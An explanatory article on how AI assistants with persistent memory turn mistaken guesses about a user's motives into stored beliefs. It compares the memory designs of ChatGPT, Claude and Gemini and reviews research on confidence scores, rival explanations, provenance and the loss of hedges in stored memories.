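# Correcting mistaken inferences about a user's motives in assistants with persistent memory

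## How a wrong guess about a user becomes a stored belief

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have persistent memory, meaning they keep information about their users after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. Much of it consists of memory entries, which are short statements about the user, usually written by a language model, such as that someone is vegetarian or has a deadline in September. Some entries record an inferred motive, which is a reason for the user's actions that the user never stated.

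In one hypothetical case, a travel assistant predicts that a user will book the cheapest decent hotel, as they always have. The user picks a much more expensive one, and the assistant stores the sentence "the user now prefers luxury travel". The user chose the hotel because it is a short walk from the hospital where their mother is being treated, and would have taken a hostel on the same street. Over the following months, the assistant stops suggesting cheap restaurants and plans expensive holidays. The user may notice that the suggestions have got worse but never learns why.

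Google has warned of almost the same mistake in its own product. Woodward (2026) announced a feature in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data, and cautioned that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead it to assume the user loves golf. The user might dislike golf and be there for a son. Venkatachary (2026) gives another example in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's longer account of the feature. An emailed receipt for heavy metal tickets suggests that the user is a fan, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. In both examples the photos or receipt are genuine, but the reason inferred from them is wrong.

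### Write, retrieve, use

The assistant writes a memory entry, retrieves it in a later conversation, and uses it in an answer or an action. In the hotel error, the assistant loses some information at each step.

When the assistant writes the entry, it has only one booking and one failed prediction to go on. Many things could explain them, such as the location, an employer who was paying, a sold-out weekend, a refundable rate, or an anniversary. The assistant records one explanation and omits the rest, so nobody who reads the entry later can tell that there were others. The word "now" also implies, from a single stay, that the user's taste has changed for good. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, argues more generally that a memory log holds less of what users said than of what a system decided they meant.

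The hedge is also easily lost when the assistant stores its guess. "The user may have wanted more comfort on this trip" would have been defensible, but it is longer and vaguer than the sentence the assistant stored, and condensing tends to remove qualifications. This can happen even to qualifications the user supplied. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a mock stock portfolio with an AI and making clear that it was just for fun. Almost six months later, Grush asked about real investments, and the AI brought up one of the pretend holdings and reported its gain. A user can't tell whether "just for fun" was lost when the memory was written or at some later step.

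When a system retrieves a stored entry, the information about where it came from can be lost. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle memories, describes the simplest form of retrieval, which it says many deployed systems use. The system stores memories as sentences and gives the model all of them with each new question, typically as bullet points. "The user is vegetarian", which the user said, then appears next to "the user now prefers luxury travel", which the user did not say. The model cannot tell which one the user said unless the sentences themselves include that information.

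Early versions of ChatGPT's memory were designed to store memories that "aren't linked to specific conversations", as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* put it in 2024. ChatGPT can now list sources under a personalized answer, but the list may not show every factor behind the response, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

When a user changes assistants, the record of where a belief came from can be lost. To use the import tool in Google's *Make the switch*, the user asks their old assistant to summarize their preferences and pastes the reply into Gemini, which saves the details. Gemini would then receive the guess about luxury as text provided by the user.

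Any remaining doubt about the guess can still be lost when the assistant uses the entry. A list of five restaurants either includes the cheap noodle bar or leaves it out, however carefully the entry was worded. The user could object if the assistant wrote "since you like luxury", but an omission is very hard to notice. This is probably the most damaging loss, because the only person who knows the real reason sees nothing to correct.

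### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep memory

Companies have three common ways of keeping memory, and most products combine them. The hotel error behaves a little differently in each.

The oldest form of memory is a list of short saved notes, which is how ChatGPT's memory began in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT still offers the list as a legacy option. Gemini users can also ask for a note, as in "Remember that I don't own a car," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

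Claude now works mainly from notes too, but it saves them without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it saves individual topics as the user chats, and these stay in memory even if the user deletes the conversation they came from. When memory is stored as notes, the luxury entry is one wrong line that a user who looks for it can find and remove, though the line may not mention the booking it was based on.

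A running summary is a longer description of the user, which the system rewrites as new conversations come in and places in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. ChatGPT has moved toward this approach. Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has combined material from many chats, and in 2026 OpenAI made a stronger version of it the basis of ChatGPT's memory. Claude's older system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, also works this way, updating a summary every 24 hours and supplying it to every new conversation outside a project. In a summary, the wrong guess may no longer be a separate line. It can become part of a half-true sentence that describes the user as a frequent traveller with upscale tastes.

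The remaining method is to search past conversations and bring the relevant passages into the new one. Claude does this on paid plans, and the user can see each search. ChatGPT can draw on past chats when they seem likely to improve an answer.

Gemini relies on search most heavily. It has used past chats since February 2025, when Citron (2025) announced the feature in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. With the user's permission, it now also searches Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. According to Venkatachary, a user's emails and photos alone often exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude, so the system selects pieces for each request, a technique Google calls context packing. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether past chats, the user's own instructions or connected apps would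 help.

In November 2026 Google added a summary of Gemini's memory that users can read and edit. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that it was officially for US adults on a paid plan but already worked on a free account outside the US. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) found that it covers what Gemini has drawn from connected apps as well as chats.

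In the hotel case, search has one advantage: it returns the original evidence with its wording intact. But the system then has to interpret the booking afresh each time, and it can repeat the wrong guess without ever having stored it. If the assistant remarked on the user's new taste for luxury in the earlier chat, a search may return that remark too.

Privacy defaults can make a wrong guess harder to correct. Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health unless the user turns that on, and Gemini aims to avoid making assumptions about health unprompted. These policies are sensible, but in the hotel example the true explanation is a mother's illness, which would plausibly fall under such a rule. The assistant might then not store the real reason even after the user explains it, while the rule would not affect the luxury entry.

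### Facts, preferences and motives

Entries about a user can contain claims of quite different strength. Some are factual, such as that the user booked a certain hotel on a certain date. Records can usually settle these, although Venkatachary notes that Gemini often treats a confirmation email as proof that something happened and misses the later cancellation. A preference is a claim about what the user would choose among options of some kind, such as paying more for a hotel rather than staying far out. A motive is a claim about why the user chose that hotel.

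"The user now prefers luxury travel" is phrased as a preference, but the assistant produced it to explain a surprise, and in later conversations the assistant treats it as the user's motive.

A wrong but narrow preference does limited harm. If the assistant had stored only that the user prefers this hotel to the cheaper one across town, it would make a bad suggestion the next time the user visited the city, and the user would see it and could turn it down. A mistaken motive affects more predictions because one motive can explain many choices. Someone who wants luxury will presumably want it in restaurants, flights, holidays and presents, so the assistant can use a single booking to predict choices in all of these areas, where it has no evidence.

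The same reach makes a motive worth storing when it is right. An assistant that knew about the hospital could suggest flexible cancellation and somewhere to eat after visiting hours, and would have had no reason to change anything about the summer holiday.

Assistants also tend to use entries where they aren't relevant, even when the entries are true. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to measure the problem with 200 test cases, each pairing a question about one part of life, such as health, with irrelevant memories from other parts. A language model judged whether the memories had inappropriately influenced each answer. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%.

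The researchers generated their cases by searching for combinations likely to cause errors, so the result does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also supplied the memories ready-made, so the test covers how models use memories but not how they write them.

The figure from Pulipaka and colleagues understates the problem of wrong motives because they count a failure only when the memory is irrelevant to the question. A taste for luxury is relevant to choosing a restaurant, so better judgement about relevance wouldn't stop a model from using a false entry about it. Given the information it had, the model would be right to use the entry.

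The assistant stored a confabulated explanation for the hotel booking, meaning a plausible reason produced to account for behaviour, without evidence that it was the real reason and without any intent to deceive. The word comes from neurology, where clinicians use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with accounts they sincerely believe. A confabulated explanation can still be true. If the user had started to prefer expensive hotels that month, the entry would have been correct by luck, since one booking gave no grounds for choosing that explanation over the alternatives.

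Confabulation is one form of over-inference, which means claiming more about a user than the evidence supports. "The user always books expensive hotels" would also be over-inference, but not confabulation, because it doesn't give a reason for the user's behavior.

### Correction, change and withdrawal

The user may eventually say something that should change the record. They could mean any of three things, and the hotel story has a version of each.

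Suppose the user says, "I never wanted luxury, I just needed to be near the hospital." This corrects the stored entry, which was never true. Anything the assistant concluded from that entry may also be wrong, including the expensive holiday plans.

Now suppose the assistant had got it right and stored "the user needs hotels near the hospital where their mother is having treatment". In the spring the mother recovers and goes home. The entry was true until the situation changed, so the assistant should stop acting on it but has no reason to treat the entry as a mistake. OpenAI built its newer memory system partly for such cases. In its example, the system rewrites an entry about a coming trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over.

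The mother may instead still be ill, so the entry is accurate, but the user does not want to hear about it while planning a weekend away with friends. This is a withdrawal, in which the user takes back permission to use the information without disputing it. ChatGPT has a similar option, labelled "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references without deleting the original source.

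Confusing the three causes further errors. If the assistant handles the correction as a change, it will record that the user *used* to prefer luxury travel, which is false, and may suggest luxury travel again when the user next gets a pay rise. Handling the withdrawal as a correction is worse, because the assistant could conclude that the mother was never ill. With a change, the usual failure is that the old entry stays. Grush warns that when someone's religious beliefs shift, an assistant may save the new view, keep the old one, and answer with an awkward mix of both.

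Users rarely say which of the three they mean, and short instructions don't make it clear. For the golf photos, Woodward advises telling Gemini "I don't like golf". Someone who never liked golf could say this, and so could someone who has stopped liking it. The instruction also doesn't mention the son, so Gemini would have hundreds of photos from a golf course, a user who doesn't like golf, and still no reason for the visits. The travel assistant was in much the same position when it invented an explanation about luxury.

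## The case for inferring motives and recording the doubt

One view is that the travel assistant was right to look for a reason for the expensive hotel, and that its only mistake was storing a single guess as fact. On this view, a better assistant would still infer motives, but it would also record how sure it was, the evidence for its guess, and which other explanations were still possible.

People who hold this view can point to how little users say. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a user who has forgotten to buy dog food tells an assistant to just buy some and have it delivered. She names no brand, flavour, size or address, and would presumably be annoyed if the assistant asked for all four.

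An assistant can buy dog food using stored facts alone, but other requests are harder to serve well without knowing why the user is making them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, suggest that a student who keeps asking ChatGPT to do her homework may want to learn the subject but have too many other commitments. From her behaviour alone, an assistant would infer only that she wants the homework done. If she does want to learn, an assistant that gets steadily better at doing her homework is working against that goal.

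An assistant that refuses to guess at motives and repeats whatever the user did last time is still assuming that the user did it because they wanted to. That is also a claim about motive, but nobody can check it because nobody wrote it down.

### Grundy and its stereotypes

The idea is much older than language models. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, the computer scientist Elaine Rich (1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and recommended novels. User modelling is the study of how programs represent the people who use them, and the *Preface* to a 1988 volume on the subject names Grundy as one of two possible starting points for the field.

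Rich let the program guess because questions take time and the answers may be wrong. She cited experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson suggesting that people are bad at reporting their own mental processes.

Grundy first asked new users to describe themselves in a few words. Each word it recognised could activate a stereotype, meaning a cluster of characteristics that tend to occur together. The stereotype for a sports person, for example, predicted a taste for thrills of 5 and a taste for romance of −5, on a scale from −5 to 5. Each prediction also had a confidence rating from 0 to 1000, which was 700 for thrills and 500 for romance. The stereotypes were crude. The first name John was enough to activate one for men, which predicted a high tolerance for violence.

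The program combined these predictions into a profile of the user. Each entry had an attribute, a value, a rating and a list of justifications, which named the stereotypes or statements behind it. One user told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual. Her profile listed her level of education as 5, with a rating of 900 and one justification. It listed her piety as −3, with a rating of only 423, because the three stereotypes behind that entry conflicted.

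The justifications mattered most when a user rejected a book. In Rich's sample conversation, a user who had described himself as Jewish, among other things, was offered a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he said it didn't sound good, Grundy went through its reasons for the choice, roughly in order of how doubtful they were. It asked whether the trouble was the depth of the characters, then the amount of romance, then the book's politics. He said no to each. It then asked whether he was interested in the relationship of man to God, and he wasn't. Grundy had inferred that interest from the word "Jewish", and it now changed the entry.

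The travel assistant could have done something similar. When its prediction failed, it could have asked whether location or price had decided the matter.

However, Grundy could ask only about reasons already on its list. A reader who turned the novel down because his sister had just left a convent would have answered no to everything, or would have said yes to religion and caused the program to record something false about his interests. Grundy also stopped at the first yes, to ask as little as possible.

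Rich tested the program, Grundy, on 23 people. At the end of each conversation, the user also received some random book suggestions for comparison. Users said they might like 72% of the books Grundy chose for them (102 of 141) and 47% of the random ones (54 of 114). The difference is real, but random choice is a weak baseline, and the test did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the stereotypes.

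One of Rich's examples shows that several inferences can support the same mistake. Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them were. The tenth was definitely not, although he matched three stereotypes that predicted this interest and most of the others matched only one.

In a later article, *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) called such profiles "collections of good guesses". She argued that a program that builds its own profile of a user must therefore represent its confidence in each fact, and be able to resolve conflicts and update the profile. A memory made of plain sentences has no place to store that confidence.

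Grundy's ratings also didn't record alternative explanations. If a user said they didn't watch television, Grundy inferred, with a rating of 800 out of 1000, that they were the kind of person who avoids it, probably educated and serious. In a note beside the rule, Rich concedes that the person might be unable to afford a set. The program accounted for that possibility only in the 200 points missing from the rating, and had no separate entry for it that later evidence could strengthen.

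### Inferring motives from days of computer use

Grundy worked from a handful of words, whereas the system built by Zhao and colleagues takes screenshots of everything a person does at a computer. It turns these into plain observations, for example, that a user asked for a paper to sound more theoretical and then complained that the new draft was too pretentious. A language model then looks for observations that repeat or conflict, and proposes a motive that would explain them. In this case, it proposed that the user wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible.

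The system does this for each day and then across days, so that it can distinguish recurring motives from those confined to a single afternoon. One observation can support several motives, and the system keeps each motive linked to its evidence. For example, someone who juggles administrative tasks may be overcommitted if they have also volunteered for extra duties, or may be putting off something harder if important work is unfinished.

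Nine people let the system watch them for at least four days, then rated its statements alongside those of an earlier system, General User Models, which mostly reports what people do. Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, of whether each statement was accurate and whether it revealed "something important about who I am, not just what I do". The inferred motives scored higher than the earlier system's statements for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72).

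The paper concludes that the motives were deeper without a loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This seems generous, since a study with nine participants could easily have missed a real loss, and the researchers had expected one because interpretation is riskier than description. An average also hides the statements that were plainly wrong, which are the ones that would do harm in a persistent memory. And if people report their own motives as badly as Rich feared, their ratings are an imperfect check on accuracy.

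A second study tested whether knowing the motives made help better. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their tasks. The agent had the inferred motives for half of the actions and only relevant facts about the task for the other half. One participant was writing a report, and the system had inferred that she switched between sites more when her work felt uncertain. The agent offered to split the report into small steps with scheduled breaks when it had that motive, and offered an outline when it had only the task facts. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the actions based on motives 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs, and the others 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

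This is the best evidence here that inferring motives can improve help. The agent helped more when it worked from inferred motives than when it worked from task facts. But no version worked from what participants had said they needed, so the study didn't test whether inferring motives is better than asking.

The mistakes in these studies resemble the hotel error. The system observed that one participant cooked with friends and also had research to do, and inferred that the cooking was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, and the statement briefly made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. Another participant found several statements skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. A third called the statements "dramatized", and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to overinterpret behaviour. They suggest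 adding estimates of uncertainty or letting the model decline to interpret, and describe both as open problems. Behavior Latticing infers motives and keeps the evidence for them, but it does not yet record how uncertain they are.

### Attaching a confidence to each guess

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe a program they built that watches a person's computer activity and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the program gives "User is invited to friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0 and the more speculative "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" a confidence of 0.4. It also stores its reasoning, the observations behind each statement, and an estimate of how quickly the statement will go out of date.

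After a new event, the program proposes a statement, retrieves similar ones from its store, and revises them together. In an example from the first author's computer, the store held "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. The author then sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the program added a second statement, also at 6. It merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. The conclusion may well be right, since the author admits to being an ice cream enthusiast, but it goes further than either observation and reached maximum confidence after only two.

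Revision can also lower confidence. A statement whose confidence falls to zero stays in the store for transparency, but searches no longer return it by default. If a user rejects a suggestion, the program treats the rejection as one more observation and has to infer what the user disliked, whereas Grundy would have asked the user.

To test the confidence scores, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people feed the program their last 200 emails and judge a sample of its statements. They judged 76% of the statements accurate, including every one with a confidence of 10. When the scores were off, they were mostly too low, which is safer than being too high.

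The researchers summarised this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. The full program scored 0.17, and a version that could not search its older statements scored 0.36, so searching helped a great deal. But a program that gave every statement the same confidence of 0.76 would have done almost as well, scoring about 0.18, although nobody could have known in advance to use 0.76.

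The 76% also covers everything from plain facts to feelings, such as one user's annoyance at notifications from a particular website, so it is not an accuracy rate for motives. The program could also be wrong with fairly high confidence, as when it inferred one participant's interests from a phishing email they had received.

### The hotel booking in numbers

With a single confidence score, an assistant can record that it may be wrong about luxury, but not what else might be true. It needs rival explanations for that. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, shows how these explanations help.

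Suppose the assistant knows only that the user will pay more than usual for a hotel. From its experience of other travellers, it gives a probability of 0.5 that the user wants luxury, 0.2 that they want to be near a particular place, and 0.3 that they want quiet. The user then books this hotel. The assistant estimates that the probability of that choice would be 0.6 if the user wanted either luxury or to be near a particular place, and 0.3 if they wanted quiet. All these numbers are invented.

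To update, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.30, 0.12 and 0.09. It then divides each by their total, 0.51, so that the results add to 1. The updated probability of luxury is about 0.59.

Next the hotel offers a more expensive room, and the user declines. Someone who wanted luxury would decline with probability 0.1, someone who only needed the location with probability 0.8, and someone who wanted quiet with probability 0.5. The same calculation now makes location the most likely motive by a wide margin.

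| Motive | Starting probability | Likelihood of this booking | After the booking | Likelihood of declining | After declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Nearness | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Quiet | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

The booking was equally likely under either motive, so luxury remained two and a half times as probable as nearness after it. That ratio came entirely from the assistant's assumptions about other travellers. An assistant that stored "the user now prefers luxury travel" at this point would have recorded its own starting assumption as something it had learned about the user.

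The declined room helps the assistant tell the two motives apart only if it still has nearness on its list. If it had stored only luxury, it would have no other motive to rate as more likely. It could ignore the refusal, or explain it away by deciding that the user likes luxury but is short of money this month.

Probabilities also help the assistant decide when a guess is good enough to act on. Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant that weighs the chance that a suggestion will be useful against the harm a bad one would do. Suppose the user would value an expensive holiday plan only if they wanted luxury, a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, and saying nothing does neither. The assistant should then suggest the plan if the probability that the user wants luxury is above one half, so it would do so after the booking (0.59) but not after the declined room (0.18). If a bad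 plan does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the booking alone would not be enough.

### Keeping several candidates

In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a memory like this for AI agents. Their main example is an online service that stops responding. An ordinary memory might store "the service failed", and the agent would then avoid the service and never find out that it was only busy. Belief Memory can store "failed" and "temporarily busy" as separate candidates, each with its own probability, and show the agent both at retrieval.

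The system updates probabilities with a simpler formula than Bayes' rule. When new evidence supports a candidate, the system replaces the old probability *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), where *s* is the strength of the evidence as judged by a language model. For example, evidence of strength 0.7 raises a candidate from 0.7 to 0.91. The system caps the result at 0.99, so no candidate becomes certain. If the evidence supports a rival instead, the candidate's probability drops to 0.25, whatever it was before.

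Liao and colleagues tested whether this helps an agent recover from mistakes in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating something and putting it away. They planted 102 flawed conclusions in its memory. Each contradicted the best action and ranked high in retrieval, while the correct conclusion was not retrieved. For each flawed conclusion, they updated the memory ten times with observations drawn at random from a set of five that pointed to the correct conclusion and five that were misleading. They counted a flawed conclusion as corrected if the correct one ended up ranked above it. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that kept a single conclusion, and took 4.75 updates on average.

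That supports the claim that keeping rival explanations makes errors easier to reverse. But the errors concerned household tasks, where an agent can go and look, and half of the prepared evidence pointed to the truth. This leaves open whether an assistant that has begun to plan around luxury would ever collect such evidence.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. The full agent completed about 60% of household tasks. It completed 52% when they kept the rival candidates but hid the probabilities, and 29% when they kept only the most likely candidate. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from having the alternatives, even without the probabilities. The probabilities mattered more on questions about long conversations, where hiding them lowered the average score from 42 to 29 out of 100, and keeping a single candidate lowered it to 23.

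Liao and colleagues' update rules would handle the hotel less well than the calculation above. The system raises every new candidate to at least 0.7, so a guess about luxury that deserved 0.4 would start at 0.7 or higher. Support for one candidate also cuts its rivals to 0.25, so the latest observation alone can reverse the ranking. If nearness were ahead and luxury had fallen to 0.25, one piece of evidence for luxury with a strength of 0.7 would raise luxury to about 0.78 and cut nearness to 0.25.

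The language model's instructions for reading conversations also limit it to facts that the conversation supports. That is sensible for a memory of facts, but it means the system isn't designed to list the possible reasons behind a booking.

### Recording evidence, scope and status in words

HabitusMem expresses doubt in words instead of numbers. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations it applies to), and its status (whether it still holds). For the hotel, a record might read "chose an expensive hotel; evidence: one booking; scope: this trip; status: active". That record would give an assistant little reason to plan an expensive summer holiday.

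Lu and colleagues start from an equation for what an assistant should believe about a user whose preferences can change:

*b*ₜ(*z*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) ∫ *p*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*ₜ₋₁) d*z*ₜ₋₁

Here *z* stands for the user's preferences and circumstances, *o* for what the assistant has just observed, and *b* for the probability it gives to each possibility. The right-hand part adjusts the assistant's previous belief for the chance that the user has changed since. The term *p*(*o*ₜ | *z*ₜ) then weights each possibility by how well it predicts the new observation. The hotel calculation leaves out change by assuming the user had the same motive when they booked and when they declined the room. An assistant that included change could also allow for the mother's recovery in the spring.

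HabitusMem uses this equation to work out what a record should contain, but never computes it. Instead, a fairly small language model is trained to write the records. For every new request, the model rereads the user's past interactions and writes a fresh memory, so a bad guess does not automatically carry over, though the model can still make the same one again.

On PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, a large model answered 53.7% correctly with HabitusMem, 48.9% with the best competing memory system, and 56.9% when given the whole history. With a different model, HabitusMem scored 48.4%, again ahead of the other memory systems. On VitaBench 2.0, in which agents place orders and book travel for simulated users, HabitusMem raised the first model's average score from 0.09 without any memory to 0.33, about the same as with the whole history (0.34).

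Little of this comes from recording the doubt. When Lu and colleagues trained a version that wrote plain sentences, without the evidence, scope and status, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by 1.3 points with one model and 1.9 with the other. Hiding the current request from the model that writes the memory lowered accuracy by about 14 points. The benchmark may contain few questions on which the extra fields matter, but these results support them only modestly.

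The researchers also wrote short tests of the fields themselves, and the results were less encouraging. The models that read the records often failed to act on them, which limits the value of keeping careful records. In ten tests, the user had asked the assistant to stop using a preference. HabitusMem marked the preference as retracted every time, but one model answered only one test correctly and the other only two. In another ten, the user held a preference only when with a partner and asked for something to do alone. One model got all ten right and the other got two.

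The status field does record when information has been withdrawn, which a probability cannot do because, as Lu and colleagues point out, withdrawing information doesn't make it any less likely to be true. HabitusMem can mark a withdrawn entry as retracted and an outdated preference as superseded. It has no separate status for an entry that was never true, such as the luxury entry.

### How far to trust the numbers

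Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so about six in ten claims marked 0.6 are correct. Most of the figures in these systems are text that a language model generated when prompted to rate its confidence. Liao and colleagues state that their figures are scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. Shaikh and colleagues checked theirs against people's judgements, with fairly good results, but the check covered statements of all kinds, not just motives, and involved only 18 people.

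Small errors in such figures can change the answer. The hotel calculation assumed a likelihood of 0.1 that someone who wanted luxury would decline a costlier room. Perhaps the first room was already very comfortable, and 0.4 would be fairer. The probability that the user wanted luxury would then be 0.46, against 0.37 for nearness, and the assistant would go on suggesting expensive restaurants. The record would not show that the conclusion depended on that one estimate.

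A missing motive is harder to notice than a bad estimate. Suppose the user's employer chose the hotel. None of the three motives explains the booking well, so the assistant might give it likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The probabilities after the booking are the same as before: 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities of the listed motives add up to 1, however badly all of them fit. An assistant could treat a very small total as a sign that it has missed a motive. Here the total is 0.017 instead of 0.51. It could also keep an entry for "some other reason", but it would have to invent a likelihood for that too.

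However, the candidate motives can be useful without being complete. None of the three includes a hospital or a mother, so an assistant that settled on nearness would still not know why the user was there. But it would look for hotels on the right street and leave plans for the summer holiday unchanged. Whether behaviour can narrow down the candidates even that far depends on how many different motives would produce the same choices.

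## The case for storing only what the user said or accepted

On another view, the travel assistant should not have stored a reason for the booking, even with a probability attached. The user didn't say why they made the booking, so the memory entry should record only the hotel and date. If the user later mentions that the hotel is near the hospital, the assistant can store that too, preferably in the user's own words.

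During a conversation, the assistant may still guess that the user has more money to spend, for example, and ask about it. But it may not save the guess among things the user said, where it could be retrieved in later conversations. It may save a claim about what the user wants only if the user says it or accepts it as a suggestion. With each claim, the assistant also saves its provenance, which covers who said it, when, and which parts the assistant inferred.

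### How a casual remark becomes a fact

Much of the evidence for this view concerns the step when a system writes a memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations for AI agents to use later. The conversations mentioned a fictional employee called Alice, and an agent then used the stored entry about her to approve or refuse her requests for access to company resources.

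In one example, a user complaining about a broken coffee machine added that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem dated the promotion "last week", which stops being accurate a week later.

In the most ordinary version of the test, nobody tries to mislead the agent. Alice became an administrator but is now a viewer again, the lowest level. When the same conversation mentioned that change, both products stored it, and the agent wrongly approved none of 16 requests. But when the change happened somewhere the products had no access to, the old entry remained, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

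No memory system could have recorded a change that nobody reported. Kwon objects that the entry did not show that it rested on one offhand remark, so the agent had no reason to check it. Because Kwon constructed the conversations, the percentages show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

For comparison, Kwon also tested a store that saves each message verbatim, which kept the original wording. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the five phrasings printed in the paper are casual, with no "probably" or "I think", so the two products had little doubt to remove. A smaller test with a third product, Zep, is more informative because its remarks did contain hedges. Zep kept the doubt in "probably an admin" for all 12 people but stored "rumor has it" remarks as flat facts for 11 of them, although it also kept the original messages.

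Condensing tends to remove hedges partly because developers judge a memory system by how little text it keeps and how well it answers questions from that text, and a word like "reportedly" seldom helps answer a question. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a hedge's format affects how often it is kept. Each of 60 claims came with a note of its source and certainty, either in brackets after the claim or in separate labelled fields. A language model then condensed eight such notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the doubt 56% of the time when it was in a labelled field and 41% when it was in brackets. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it 30% and 14% of the time. Making the bracketed note longer did not help.

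The problem with inferred motives is usually something the model has added. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". A conversation may mention the move and the job without connecting them, and the model adds the "because". They audited 400 entries that language models had written from long conversations, and 17–21% still lacked support after a wider search of the conversation history. Additions were also the main fault in a labelled set of entries that Kwon (2026) examined in *FACTWASH*, where 27 of the 29 bad entries contained something fabricated or inferred.

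A second model can't reliably enforce the rule by checking entries before the system stores them. Liu and Zhao's checkers let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. Checking an entry only against the passages it cites also flags entries that are supported. Nearly 60% of the entries that looked unsupported on that test had support elsewhere in the history.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also erase the record of where an entry came from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting agent memory into production, describes a step that merged similar entries and rebuilt their details from a fixed list of fields, silently dropping anything not on the list, including the count of evidence supporting each entry. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that any entry an agent might act on keep its source, its date, its revision history and the identity of the person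 it concerns. Some systems already do part of this, such as the one in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which records who said what and classifies each entry as a fact about the world, an experience, an opinion or an observation.

### Confident wording and stated sources

Keeping the source helps little if models ignore it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested whether they do by removing the memory products and putting one false sentence about Alice directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the share of requests each model wrongly approved.

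| Wording | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" that she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
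| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Expressing doubt made a large difference, while naming the source made almost none, except with Haiku. But not all hedges worked equally well, and four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin". Several of these models are now old. A newer one, GPT-5.4, wrongly approved only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay, though its smaller version still approved 41%.

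If assistants treat entries about users in the same way, adding "inferred from one booking" to "the user now prefers luxury travel" might not help much. The claim itself would have to be worded tentatively. When Kwon told the model that extracts facts to keep any hedges, wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on facts that users had stated plainly.

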